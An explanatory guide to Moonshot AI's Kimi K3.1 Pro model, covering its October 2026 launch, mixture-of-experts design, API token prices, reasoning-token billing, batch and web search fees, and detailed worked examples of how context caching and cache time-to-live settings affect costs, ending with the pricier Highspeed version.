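# Kimi K3.1 Pro: API prices, the Highspeed version and access through Kimi products

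## What Moonshot launched in October 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model that writes text and computer code in response to instructions and can also take images as input. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 23 October 2026, together with a faster version, Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a usage allowance in Moonshot's own applications. Developers can connect their own software to the model and pay $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, about three to four characters long in English.

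### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot uses the name Kimi for its assistant, the products around it and the models that run them. The company's previous flagship model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. No other open-source model had as many, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). K3's prices were also well below those of the premium models it was challenging, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

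*Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annualised recurring revenue had passed $1 billion by August, up from $300 million in June, and might pass $2 billion by the end of the year. Moonshot had said early in 2026 that it earned far more abroad than in China. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives some importance to what customers pay and whether they renew.

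Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with substantially more computing power devoted to post-training. Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge to follow instructions, operate tools or keep going through a long job. Most of the extra post-training effort went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Moonshot ran this training jointly across hundreds of fields of work.

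Moonshot did not repeat the pre-training for K3.1 Pro, which still has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company rounds this up when it advertises the model as "3T-class", and some launch reports wrongly gave the count as three trillion. Huxiu points out that the phrase does not mean the model has grown.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only a small part of its network to process each token. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives about 104 billion active parameters for the model, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives the same number for its predecessor. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts. Each token passes through a little under 4% of the parameters, though the servers must still hold all of them. The number of active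 parameters largely determines how much computation a token needs, and on that measure K3.1 Pro should cost Moonshot about as much to run as K3 did, although the company set its prices a third lower.

问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with gated sparse attention. Attention is how a model relates each token to the others in the text. Full attention uses all the earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation when the text is very long, whereas sparse attention uses a selection of them. The change therefore reduces the computation needed for long inputs. This may explain part of the price cut, though that is a guess. It also means that describing K3.1 Pro as "K3 with more post-training" is slightly too simple.

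*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 44 for K3 and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model improved most on long coding and tool-using jobs. In Moonshot's own comparison, it trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 30 points on a test of scientific computing.

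### The launch

Sources differ by a day on the release date because of time zones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, dates the release to the evening of Friday 23 October. It was then the early hours of Saturday the 24th in China, so Chinese reports use that date. Huxiu counts 99 days since K3.

Moonshot began selling two versions, the standard kimi-k3.1-pro and kimi-k3.1-pro-highspeed. The Highspeed version costs twice as much for both input and output and, according to Moonshot, produces output two to three times faster. Both became available on the same day through the Kimi assistant, Kimi Work, Kimi Code and the Kimi API. Moonshot had released K3 through the same four channels in July, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3*.

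Moonshot also promised to release the model's full weights (its trained parameters) by 4 November, and it did. Publishing the weights makes it an open-weight model, which other companies can run on their own machines and sell access to, so buyers may not be limited to Moonshot's prices.

Moonshot began its K3.1 series with its most capable model, K3.1 Pro, whereas other Chinese releases that month emphasized efficiency and low cost per task. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, and MiniMax had released M3.1 Flash two days later. Huxiu reports that Moonshot is also developing a Flash version and plans to give its next flagship more parameters.

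### Tokens, context and reasoning

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common sequences of characters. A short, frequent word is usually one token, and a long, rare one may be several. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* estimates three to four characters per token for ordinary English. Moonshot's *Membership Subscription Benefits*, written for subscribers, estimates about 1 to 1.5 tokens per English word and about 1 to 2 per Chinese character. Developers can get the exact count for a particular text from a calculation service on Moonshot's platform. Prices are per million tokens, which Moonshot abbreviates to MTok.

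Input tokens are everything sent to the model in a request, including the question, any instructions, the text of any attached document and any earlier conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates in reply. By Moonshot's rule of thumb, a 10,000-word contract in English is 10,000 to 15,000 input tokens, and a 500-word summary of it is 500 to 750 output tokens.

That output figure leaves out the reasoning tokens, which K3.1 Pro generates as it works through a problem before answering. Moonshot AI charges for the tokens in the request plus all the tokens the model generates, so reasoning is billed as output. A summary that looks like 700 tokens on the screen could therefore cost several times as much as its length suggests if the model reasoned at length first. Users can adjust the amount of reasoning but apparently cannot turn it off. In its documentation for K3, Moonshot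 AI says that thinking mode is always on and advises anyone who finds it too slow to choose a lower effort level. For K3.1 Pro, Willison lists only low, medium and max levels.

K3.1 Pro can take into account up to 1,048,576 tokens of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is four times that of Moonshot's older K2 models. At 1 to 1.5 tokens per word, it equals about 700,000 to 1.05 million English words. Input and output share the window, so a request that nearly fills it with documents leaves little room for the reasoning and the answer.

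Long conversations quickly use up the context window and money. Moonshot's instructions require developers' programs to send K3's complete previous reply back with each new message. With a second question about the contract, the program resends the contract, the first question and the first answer. With the tenth, it resends the contract and all nine earlier questions and answers. Much of the input in a long job is therefore text that the model has already processed, so Moonshot's lower price for repeated input has a large effect on the job's cost.

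### What an API is

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another. A developer's program sends a request over the internet to Moonshot's servers, which run the model and return a reply in a form the program can read. The developer needs an account on Moonshot's platform and an API key, a secret code that identifies who is making the request and whom to charge.

On launch day, Willison took a general-purpose command-line tool he had already written, gave it the address of Moonshot's servers, his key and the model name kimi-k3.1-pro, and asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He set the reasoning effort to low and saved the reasoning and the drawing in separate files. He didn't have to adapt the tool to Kimi because Moonshot's platform accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The platform also offers an interface compatible with Anthropic's, so a company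 with software built for either supplier can try K3.1 Pro without rewriting much of it.

Through the API, a developer gets the model rather than a finished assistant. By default, models on the API have no access to the internet or to databases, so the developer has to add tools for that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi API overview* lists customer-service systems and searches of a company's private documents among the typical uses. In such uses, the end user may never learn which model is answering.

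### Two ways of paying

Moonshot keeps two separate systems of payment, and a customer who confuses them can easily buy the wrong thing.

Moonshot AI's *Compare with Other Kimi Products* describes the API platform as pay-as-you-go "with no subscription plan". Moonshot charges for the tokens in each request and its reply at the published rates. Large companies can negotiate an enterprise plan with the sales department.

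A Kimi membership is a monthly or yearly subscription. Moonshot AI's *Membership plans overview* lists international plans from $19 to $199 a month with monthly billing, and China has separate plans priced in yuan. The fee includes a quota of credits that refreshes each month, and unused credits do not carry over. Moonshot deducts credits according to the tokens a member's tasks use. When the credits run out, a task in progress can finish, but the member cannot start a new one without waiting for the next refresh, moving to a more expensive plan or buying an Extra Usage pack, which charges by use for anything beyond the quota.

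A membership caps the bill, but users can't be sure how much work the fee will cover. Huxiu reports complaints from some early users of K3.1 Pro that a single job with Kimi's 3D-Maker feature consumed so many tokens that it used up their quota. On the API, the same job would have resulted in a larger charge instead.

Each of the four places where K3.1 Pro went on sale belongs to one of the two systems. Moonshot AI's *What are the differences between Kimi, Kimi Work, Kimi Code* sorts the applications mainly by where they run and whom they suit:

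- Kimi is the online assistant, on the web and in a mobile app, for questions, writing, research and the production of documents or websites, and its paid use comes under a membership.
- Kimi Work is a program for Mac and Windows computers that carries out office tasks with the user's own files and applications, and it draws on the same membership credits.
- Kimi Code is a set of tools for programmers, which they use from the command line or inside the code editor VS Code, and the membership plans that include it charge it to those credits as well.
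- The Kimi API is the connection for developers' own software, and Moonshot bills it by the token, separately from any membership.

Because the credits are shared, a week of heavy use in Kimi Code leaves fewer for research in the assistant. The credits do not cover the API platform. The most likely source of confusion is that Kimi Code also has an API, which members can use with their quota, but Moonshot treats it as separate from the Kimi API. A programmer with a $199 membership who wants to build K3.1 Pro into their own product still needs an account on the API platform and pays for every token there.

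## The price per token and how a request is billed

Moonshot's three main API prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro are $2.00 per MTok of uncached input, $0.20 per MTok of cached input and $10.00 per MTok of output. The servers process uncached input from scratch, while for cached input they reuse stored results from a recent request. Willison took the $2.00 and $10.00 prices from Moonshot's dollar price list on launch day. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex, lists all three prices, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the cached price as a 90% discount.

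All three prices are a third lower than those Moonshot set for K3 in July, listed in its *Flagship Model Kimi K3 Pricing*.

| Price per MTok | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Output | $10.00 | $15.00 |

Moonshot cut every price by a third, so a job that uses the same number of tokens costs a third less on K3.1 Pro than on K3, whatever its mix of input and output. The saving shrinks if K3.1 Pro reasons for longer than K3, and it disappears if the new model uses 50% more tokens of every kind. On both models, one output token costs as much as five uncached input tokens or fifty cached ones.

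Moonshot AI's *API pricing*, a help page from August, says K3 has "no tiering by context length". This means the price per token doesn't rise for longer requests, whereas some AI companies have charged more once a request passes a certain length. The same seems to be true of K3.1 Pro, for which ModelIndex shows a single standard rate. At that rate, the input alone costs about $2 for a request that nearly fills the context window.

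Moonshot runs a separate API platform for China, with prices in yuan. K3 launched there at ¥20 per MTok for uncached input, ¥2 for cached input and ¥100 for output. If Moonshot made the same cut in yuan, K3.1 Pro would cost about ¥13.3, ¥1.33 and ¥66.7. Moonshot may well have rounded these awkward figures, so they are only a rough guide for customers in China.

### Calculating the cost of a request

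The basic charge for a request to K3.1 Pro is:

**Cost = (uncached input tokens × $2.00 + cached input tokens × $0.20 + output tokens × $10.00) ÷ 1,000,000**

Suppose a developer sends the model 200,000 tokens of company reports, none of them cached, and the model generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input costs 200,000 × $2.00 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.40. The output costs 8,000 × $10.00 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.08. The total is $0.48. On K3, the same request would have cost $0.72, with $0.60 for the input and $0.12 for the output.

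In this example, the output accounts for less than 4% of the tokens but a sixth of the bill. Its share of the bill rises quickly as the documents get shorter. If the developer sent only 20,000 tokens of reports and the model again generated 8,000, the input would cost $0.04 and the output $0.08.

The formula leaves out tax, fees for tools such as web search, and cache writes. Moonshot AI bills cache writes separately, at a rate that depends on how long it stores the text.

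Developers can check the charge because each API reply includes a count of the tokens used. In Moonshot AI's published sample replies, the input count is labelled prompt_tokens and the output count completion_tokens. The samples also include a total, but it is little use for working out the cost because output tokens are much more expensive than input tokens.

The cost of a request is harder to know in advance, because the developer can count the input before sending it but the length of the output depends on the model. ModelIndex gives K3.1 Pro's maximum output as 943,718 tokens, which would cost about $9.44. Few requests are likely to come near that, but a faulty program that sends thousands of requests overnight could become expensive. Moonshot AI recommends setting max_tokens, a field in the request that limits how much the model can generate. The limit presumably applies to the reasoning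 as well as the answer. If so, a developer who sets it too low could pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

### Reasoning as a cost

Moonshot bills reasoning tokens at the full output price, as do other companies that sell access to Kimi models. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 API Guide* states that "reasoning tokens count as output", and EmpirioLabs' *Kimi K3 API* describes the same policy.

For short jobs, the reasoning can be the largest item on the bill. Moonshot's estimates vary, but they put a 10,000-word contract at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so reading it costs 2 to 4 cents. A 500-word summary costs a cent at most. If the model generates 6,000 tokens of reasoning before it writes the summary, that adds 6 cents, more than the contract and the summary combined.

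Reasoning is always on, and the only control over it is the reasoning_effort field, which sets how much the model does. Moonshot AI lists three values for K3.1 Pro, which are low, high (the middle level) and max. Willison's launch-day post gives them as low, medium and max, but "medium" was probably a slip. He said he ran the same drawing test on K3 at the same three levels, and Moonshot's documentation for K3 also lists high as the middle one.

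The reasoning_effort field defaults to max, so a program that doesn't set it gets the deepest reasoning, and usually the largest bill, for every request, even trivial ones. When K3 came out in July, max was the only level, so programs written then may not set the field. Moonshot had added low and high by September.

The effort level changes how many tokens the model generates, but not the price per token. How much a lower level saves depends on the rest of the request. Suppose it reduces the output from 8,000 tokens to 3,000. In the example with 200,000 tokens of company reports, the cost falls by about 10%, from $0.48 to $0.43. For a 500-token question with no documents attached, it falls by more than 60%, from about 8.1 cents to 3.1 cents. Lower effort may also produce worse answers, and having to repeat a request can cancel the saving. It makes sense to try a sample of real requests at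 each level and compare both the answers and the token counts.

K3.1 Pro appears to generate more output than most models. It used 150 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. At $10.00 per MTok, that output costs $1,500, while the median amount would cost $870 at the same price. With input and caching included, the average cost was $2.11 per task. These tests are difficult, and many are long jobs with tools, so an ordinary question costs far less. Still, a buyer who looks only at the price per token will underestimate what K3.1 Pro costs compared with a model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

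Moonshot AI may charge for the same reasoning more than once in a conversation. The company says programs must resend earlier replies with their reasoning_content field, and the reasoning in that field presumably counts as input. If so, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.10 when the model generates them and up to $0.02 more with each later message, or $0.002 if they come from the cache.

### Batch inference

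Moonshot AI offers batch inference for jobs that don't need an immediate reply, such as sorting a year of customer emails by subject. The customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Moonshot AI charges 60% of the standard price for these requests, or $1.20 per MTok of uncached input and $6.00 per MTok of output, so the $0.48 request would cost about $0.29. It names K3.1 Pro and K3 as the K3-series models that support batches, so the discount doesn't seem to extend to Highspeed.

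The developer first puts the requests into a JSONL file, a text file in which each line holds one complete request and an identifier used later to match the reply to the request. All the requests in a file must use the same model. The developer then uploads the file, starts a batch and chooses a completion window, the time Moonshot has to finish the work. According to Moonshot AI's *Create Batch*, the window can be from 12 hours to seven days.

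The platform checks the file and then processes it. Meanwhile, the developer's program requests the status at intervals; Moonshot AI suggests every 10 to 60 seconds. When the batch is complete, the program downloads a file of results and, if any requests failed, a second file of errors. Developers can cancel a batch while it is running.

If a batch isn't finished when its window closes, it expires. Moonshot AI says longer windows make completion more likely and suggests three or seven days for large datasets. A company that needs results by Monday morning therefore can't count on a 12-hour batch started on Sunday evening. Besides being cheaper, batches are exempt from the limit on how many requests a customer can run at once.

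Batch files can't exceed 100 MB, which is enough for short messages but not for long documents. At three to four characters per token, a request with 200,000 tokens of English takes up about 600 to 800 kilobytes, so a thousand such requests would need at least six to eight files. Batches can also include images and video. Encoding an image directly in the file increases the image's size by about a third, and Moonshot recommends uploading large images separately and referring to them from the request.

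Batch requests can get the cached price, but customers can't rely on it. Moonshot AI's *BatchJob Pricing* describes cache hits in a batch as "best-effort", because the servers process the requests at different times and in parallel. At 60% of the standard rate, cached input would cost $0.12 per MTok, but it is safer to budget $1.20 per MTok for all input. Without a cache hit, a batch request can cost more than an ordinary one. If 190,000 of the 200,000 input tokens are a handbook that every request repeats, an ordinary request that finds the handbook in the cache costs about 14 cents, while a batch request that misses it costs about 29 cents.

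Batches are also a poor fit for agents, programs in which the model works in steps and each step depends on the result of the last. Each line in a batch file is independent, so the developer would have to wait for one batch to finish before writing the next step.

### Web search

Moonshot sells a web search tool that developers can add to its models, although its documentation has been confusing on whether customers should use it. When K3 launched in July, Moonshot AI warned that it was updating web search and advised against using the tool for the time being. That warning is out of date. By November, Moonshot AI was offering three separate services:

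- Web Search Basic finds pages that match a query.
- Web Search Pro also reads the pages and returns the passages most relevant to the query, ranked.
- URL Fetch extracts the text of a page whose address the developer already has.

Moonshot AI charges a separate rate per call for each service. It charges for a search only if it returns at least one result, and for a fetch only if it extracts some text. Developers can instead attach web search to a model request and let the system decide whether the question requires it. Moonshot AI then charges for a search call only if a search takes place.

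The fees for Moonshot's earlier search tool give some idea of the scale, though they may not apply to the new services. Moonshot AI's *WebSearch Pricing*, from May, sets the fee at $0.005 per successful call. The August help page lists $0.004, which is $1 less per thousand calls. On the Chinese platform the fee was ¥0.03, according to Moonshot AI's *API Billing Guide*.

Search results usually cost more than the search itself, because the model has to read them. In an example from Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Internet Search Functionality*, a developer asks what the company's context caching technology is. The final request contains 13,212 input tokens, of which 13,046 are search results, and the model generates 295 tokens in reply. At K3.1 Pro's prices, the search results cost about 2.6 cents and the reply 0.3 cents, and the old search fee would have added half a cent.

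Developers can therefore save more by reducing the amount of text the model reads than by looking for a cheaper search. Web Search Pro is meant to help by passing on only selected passages. Both search services return five results by default, and developers can request from one to 20. Moonshot also recommends combining related queries. Three searches on different aspects of the same Nobel Prize, for example, will return many of the same pages, and the developer pays for each search and for the model to read the duplicates.

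### Files and tax

Developers have to convert a PDF or Word document to text before the model can read it. Moonshot AI's platform can do this, and the company charges nothing for extracting the text or storing the file, though it describes this as temporary. The extracted text counts as input at the normal price when a developer includes it in a request, and it counts again in every later request that contains it.

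All of Moonshot's API prices exclude tax, which the company calculates at checkout under the rules where the customer is based. For a customer who has to pay 20% tax and can't reclaim it, the $0.48 request costs about $0.58.

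## The cache discount on repeated input

Moonshot's 90% discount on cached input can save a lot of money because programs that use language models send the same input repeatedly. A chat program, for example, resends the whole conversation with every message.

Agents repeat even more input. A coding agent might send one request to decide which file to open, another after reading it, and a third after running a test. Cloudflare, which hosts Kimi models on its own network, says each request typically contains all the earlier prompts, the conversation history and the tool definitions, which describe the actions the model can request. Often only a few lines are new. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* compares chips by replaying real coding-agent sessions on K3, and most of each request in those sessions comes from the cache. Noqta's developer guide says Moonshot reports that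 more than 90% of input in coding work with K3 comes from the cache, though that figure is second-hand.

### How the cache works

The Kimi API caches repeated input automatically. For example, a company's support assistant might begin every request with the same 20,000-token handbook and end it with a customer's question.

When the first question arrives at 9:00, Moonshot AI's servers look for a stored prefix (the unbroken opening part of a request) that matches. They find none, so the model processes the whole request and the servers store the results, which is called a cache write. The servers store prefixes in blocks. Any piece at the end that is too small to fill a block is not cached, and the customer pays the ordinary input price for it.

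At 9:03 a second customer asks something else. The servers compare the new request with the stored one from the first token onwards and reuse the results up to the first difference. The handbook is therefore a cache hit, and the model processes only the new question (and perhaps the last few lines of the handbook, if they didn't fill a block). At K3.1 Pro's prices, the handbook cost 4 cents at 9:00 and 0.4 cents at 9:03.

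Every entry has a time to live, or TTL, which is how long the servers keep it if nobody uses it. The default is five minutes. Each hit restarts the clock free of charge, so the 9:03 request extends the entry until 9:08. If questions keep arriving less than five minutes apart, a single write can last all day. If the next question doesn't come until 9:20, the entry has probably expired and the company pays to write the handbook again. Developers can't delete an entry before it expires.

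Moonshot AI separates the cache by organization. Other programs at the same company can use the stored handbook if they send exactly the same opening text. Another company that sends the same public document pays for its own cache write.

### What breaks a match

A match ends at the first difference, even if everything after it is the same. If the support assistant's requests began with the current time, the opening at 9:03 would differ from the one at 9:00, and the servers would process the entire handbook again. The developer can fix this by moving the time to the end, next to the customer's question. Using a date without a time would also work, but would add one cache write a day.

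Random identifiers near the start cause the same problem, as does reordering the reference documents. Moonshot AI advises developers to put instructions, tool definitions and reference material first, in fixed wording and order, and questions and tool results last.

Some changes that prevent cache hits are hard to spot. In *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, a thread on Moonshot's developer forum, a user of the older K2.5 model noticed that cache hits fell whenever he sent a follow-up message. A reply, apparently from a Moonshot employee, explained that programs often remove the model's old reasoning when they reassemble a conversation. The new request then differs from the stored one where the reasoning used to be, so the model has to process everything after that point again. Extra spaces or reordered fields in the tool definitions also prevent cache hits.

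Trimming old reasoning from a conversation with K3.1 Pro therefore usually costs more than it saves, and Moonshot also says to send the reasoning back. If a program removes 10,000 tokens of reasoning from near the start of a 100,000-token conversation, each later request costs 0.2 cents less because it has fewer cached tokens. But in the next request, the 90,000 tokens after the removed reasoning are billed at full price, which is 18 cents instead of 1.8. The program would need about 80 more requests to recover the difference.

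A request can also miss the cache even when its text matches exactly. Moonshot runs several clusters of machines, and according to the forum reply, a follow-up request may go to one that doesn't hold the stored prefix. To make this less likely, a developer can give all requests in a conversation the same prompt_cache_key, which the system uses to send them to the same cluster. This advice dates from K2.5, but the field should still be worth trying if cache hits are inconsistent.

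### What the servers store

A match must start at the beginning of the input because of how the model processes text. In conventional attention, the model calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called key and value vectors, and uses them when it processes later tokens. These vectors depend on the token and the text before it. Adding text at the end leaves them valid, so the servers can save and reuse them. Changing a word near the start alters the vectors for everything that follows.

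Kimi K3 makes this more difficult because most of its attention layers don't keep separate vectors for each token. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 69 of the model's 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). A KDA layer keeps one fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, and overwrites it with every new token. K3.1 Pro still has this mixed design, according to vLLM, an open-source software project for running language models.

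The difference is like that between a shop's receipts and its running total. You can work out the takings at noon from the receipts, but not from the closing total unless you also wrote down the total at noon. Similarly, a server can resume from the middle of a stored text only if it saved the KDA state at that point.

Saving the state after every token would take far too much memory. In LMSYS's configuration, one state takes up about 54 MB, as much as the conventional layers need for 2,000 tokens. The software therefore saves states only at intervals. vLLM (2026) explains that this originally limited where a match could end. A request could share almost all its text with an earlier one and still miss the cache if the shared part didn't fill a storage block of several thousand tokens.

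Moonshot and vLLM solved this by letting a match end partway through a large block. When a new request matches, the software copies the saved state and continues from the copy, leaving the original intact for other requests. LMSYS's program, SGLang, also saves an extra state where two requests diverge, since later requests are likely to diverge there too. Moonshot contributed the K3 caching code to vLLM but may do things differently on its own servers. Customers should notice little beyond Moonshot billing some tokens just before a change as new, when they expected those tokens to be cached.

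Stored prefixes also take up a lot of memory. At LMSYS's figure of about 27 KB per token, a 100,000-token prefix needs 2.7 GB for the conventional layers alone. vLLM gives a similar figure of 3.8 GB for K2.5 and notes that a machine serving many long sessions can quickly run out of memory and have to discard stored prefixes. This is presumably why Moonshot deletes unused entries after a few minutes and charges more to keep them for an hour.

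### What a cache write costs

Moonshot lists cache writes as a separate item on the bill, but with the default TTL they add no extra charge. Each input token is billed once, as uncached input, a cache write or cached input. A token that the servers process and store for five minutes counts as a write and costs the same as uncached input. Moonshot AI says the input price already included the cost of writing, and that separating the two left customers' total bills unchanged.

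A one-hour cache write costs twice as much as a five-minute one. For K3, Moonshot AI's caching guide lists $3.00 per MTok for a five-minute write, the same as ordinary input, and $6.00 for a one-hour write. The guide confirms that K3.1 Pro also has cache writes, and the same pattern would make its prices $2.00 and $4.00. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a listing in a software directory, gives those figures.

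| Input on K3.1 Pro | Price per MTok |
|---|---|
| Uncached | $2.00 |
| Written to the cache for five minutes | $2.00 |
| Written to the cache for one hour | $4.00 |
| Read from the cache | $0.20 |

The basic cost formula therefore still works with the default TTL, with writes counted as uncached input. Caching with that TTL can't make a request more expensive, even if the stored text is never reused. OpenAI, by comparison, charges 1.25 times its ordinary input price for a 30-minute write. With a one-hour write on K3.1 Pro, a customer who never reuses the text pays double for it.

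### Choosing between five minutes and one hour

The right TTL depends on the gaps between requests. Suppose a program sends the same 1-MTok prefix N times, always more than five minutes but less than an hour apart. With the five-minute TTL, the entry expires before each new request, so the program pays $2.00 every time. With the one-hour TTL, it pays $4.00 for the first request and $0.20 for each of the others. The cost of the prefix is:

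**Five-minute TTL: 2N dollars**

**One-hour TTL: 4 + 0.2(N − 1) dollars**

| Requests (N) | Five-minute TTL | One-hour TTL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $4.20 |
| 3 | $6.00 | $4.40 |
| 5 | $10.00 | $4.80 |
| 10 | $20.00 | $5.80 |

The one-hour TTL is cheaper from the third request onwards. Few programs send a prefix as long as the one in the table, but the break-even point is the same for shorter prefixes. For a 100,000-token prefix, every figure is a tenth as large.

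If requests are always less than five minutes apart, every request after the first hits the cache with either TTL, and the one-hour TTL just costs $2.00 more per MTok. If they are always more than an hour apart, no request hits the cache with either TTL, and the one-hour TTL doubles the cost of the prefix.

Most people's work includes both short and long gaps. If the prefix stays the same, it is enough to count the gaps of five minutes to an hour. With the short TTL, each one adds $1.80 per MTok, the difference between a write and a hit. The long TTL adds $2.00 per MTok once, so it is cheaper if there are at least two such gaps.

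Running a scheduled job more often can reduce the cost of its repeated input. For example, a program might check a website's error log every six minutes and begin each request with the same 100,000 tokens of instructions and code. With the default TTL, each request just misses the cache, and the prefix costs $2.00 an hour. If the program ran every four minutes, it would make 15 requests an hour instead of 10, but the prefix would cost only $0.30. Keeping the six-minute schedule and choosing the one-hour TTL would be cheaper still, at $0.20 an hour after an initial write of $0.40.

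Developers set the TTL with the prompt_cache_options field, which accepts 5m or 1h. In the Anthropic-compatible interface, the field is cache_control, and it must be at the top level of the request. If it is inside a message, as it may well be in software written for Anthropic's models, Moonshot's system ignores it and applies the five-minute default.

The first write sets a cache entry's time to live (TTL). A developer can't extend a five-minute entry to an hour by changing the setting later, because the old entry has to expire first. Moonshot AI also keeps five-minute and one-hour entries in separate caches, so programs that share a long document should use the same setting.

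### A coding session with 30 calls

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent makes 30 calls to K3.1 Pro. The first call contains 100,000 input tokens of instructions, tool definitions and source code. Each reply is 1,500 tokens long. Each later call adds 4,000 tokens to the input, consisting of the previous reply and about 2,500 tokens of test results or file contents. The calls are never more than five minutes apart.

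The first call costs about 21.5 cents, including 20 cents for the input. In the second call, the first 100,000 tokens come from the cache and cost 2 cents, the 4,000 new tokens cost 0.8 cents and the reply costs 1.5 cents, for a total of 4.3 cents. By the 30th call, the input has grown to 216,000 tokens, but 212,000 of them are cached, so the call costs 6.5 cents. Without a cache, it would cost about 45 cents.

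Over the whole session, the agent sends 4,740,000 input tokens. Only 216,000 of them are new.

| | Tokens | Price per MTok | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 216,000 | $2.00 | $0.432 |
| Cached input | 4,524,000 | $0.20 | $0.905 |
| Output | 45,000 | $10.00 | $0.450 |
| Total | 4,785,000 | | $1.787 |

The session costs $1.79. Without a cache, the input would cost $9.48 and the whole session $9.93, so caching saves 82%. Noqta estimates that K3's coding sessions can cost 60% to 80% less than expected from the list prices. The example saves slightly more because it assumes every possible cache hit occurs.

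Cached input is half the bill even at a 90% discount, because the agent sends the same text so many times. Its cost grows faster than the number of calls. If the session continued in the same way to 60 calls, it would cost about $4.12, or 2.3 times as much. Starting a new session for an unrelated task avoids paying to send the old history with every call.

Interruptions are fairly cheap. If the programmer goes to lunch after the 15th call, the cache entry expires and the agent has to write 156,000 tokens again, which adds 28 cents. The one-hour TTL would prevent this but add 43 cents, because all 216,000 new tokens would cost twice as much to write. With two such breaks near the middle of the session, the one-hour TTL would be cheaper.

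A design mistake such as putting a timestamp at the top of every call would raise the cost much more than a lunch break does. No input would match the cache, so the session would cost the full $9.93. If the agent also used the one-hour TTL, the session would cost about $19.41, because storing the text would cost $4.00 per MTok and none of it would be reused.

### When the discount makes a difference

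The discount saves the most when requests sent in quick succession begin with the same long text and end with a short question. In the earlier example, a single request with 200,000 tokens of company reports and 8,000 tokens of output cost $0.48. If the developer asks ten separate questions about the same reports, each within five minutes of the last, the first costs $0.48 and the others about $0.12 each, for a total of about $1.56 instead of $4.80.

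The cache discount doesn't lower the price of a single question, or of ten questions about ten different reports. A company that summarises thousands of contracts, one per request, will get cache hits only on its instructions, and only if they come before the contract and are long enough to fill a block. A daily report that reuses the same background material gets no hits on it either, because the cache entry expires long before the next day.

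Caching does not reduce the cost of output. Caching an entire 500-token question would save less than a tenth of a cent, so lowering the reasoning effort saves far more on short questions. Cached input costs the same on the Highspeed version as on the standard one, as Willison noted at launch, but everything else costs double.

A rough budget can use an average input price, based on the share of input that comes from the cache. With the five-minute TTL, the average is $1.10 per MTok if half the input is cached and $0.38 if 90% is. Raising the share from 90% to 95% lowers the average by about a quarter, to $0.29, which is worth pursuing in a large project.

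### Checking for cache hits

Each API reply lists the number of tokens read from the cache in its usage section. A simple test of caching is to send the same long request twice within five minutes. The second reply should show nearly all the input as cached. If it doesn't, something near the start of the request has probably changed, or the second request reached a different cluster.

The token-count fields depend on which interface the program uses. In the two that follow OpenAI's format, Chat Completions and Responses, the counts of cached, written and uncached tokens add up to the total input. In the Anthropic-compatible interface, Messages, input_tokens leaves out cached and written tokens, so a developer who reads it as the total will underestimate the size of the request. Programs that receive Chat Completions replies as the model generates them also have to set stream_options.include_usage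 to true to get the full breakdown at the end.

Moonshot AI's Chat Completions responses include two headers, Msh-Usage-Cache-Write-Tokens-5m and Msh-Usage-Cache-Write-Tokens-1h, which give the number of tokens written to the cache with a 5-minute and a 1-hour TTL. Both are zero when all of a request's input is already cached.

The Caching Overview page in Moonshot's console shows the hits, misses and writes for each model over a chosen period, along with the ratio of cached tokens to written tokens. In the coding session that ratio would be about 21. With the one-hour TTL, it has to exceed about 1.1 before the savings from hits cover the higher price of the writes. A company can trace a low ratio to the program responsible by exporting its monthly bill, which breaks down the daily write charges by project and API key.

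## The Highspeed version

Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed costs $4.00 per MTok of uncached input and $20.00 per MTok of output, twice as much as the standard version. Moonshot AI says it has the same capabilities at about two to three times the speed. The Chinese announcement, as reported in Yicai's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1Pro和K3.1ProHighspeed* (2026), applies this claim to output speed. Highspeed may not process input any faster, although its input price is also doubled.

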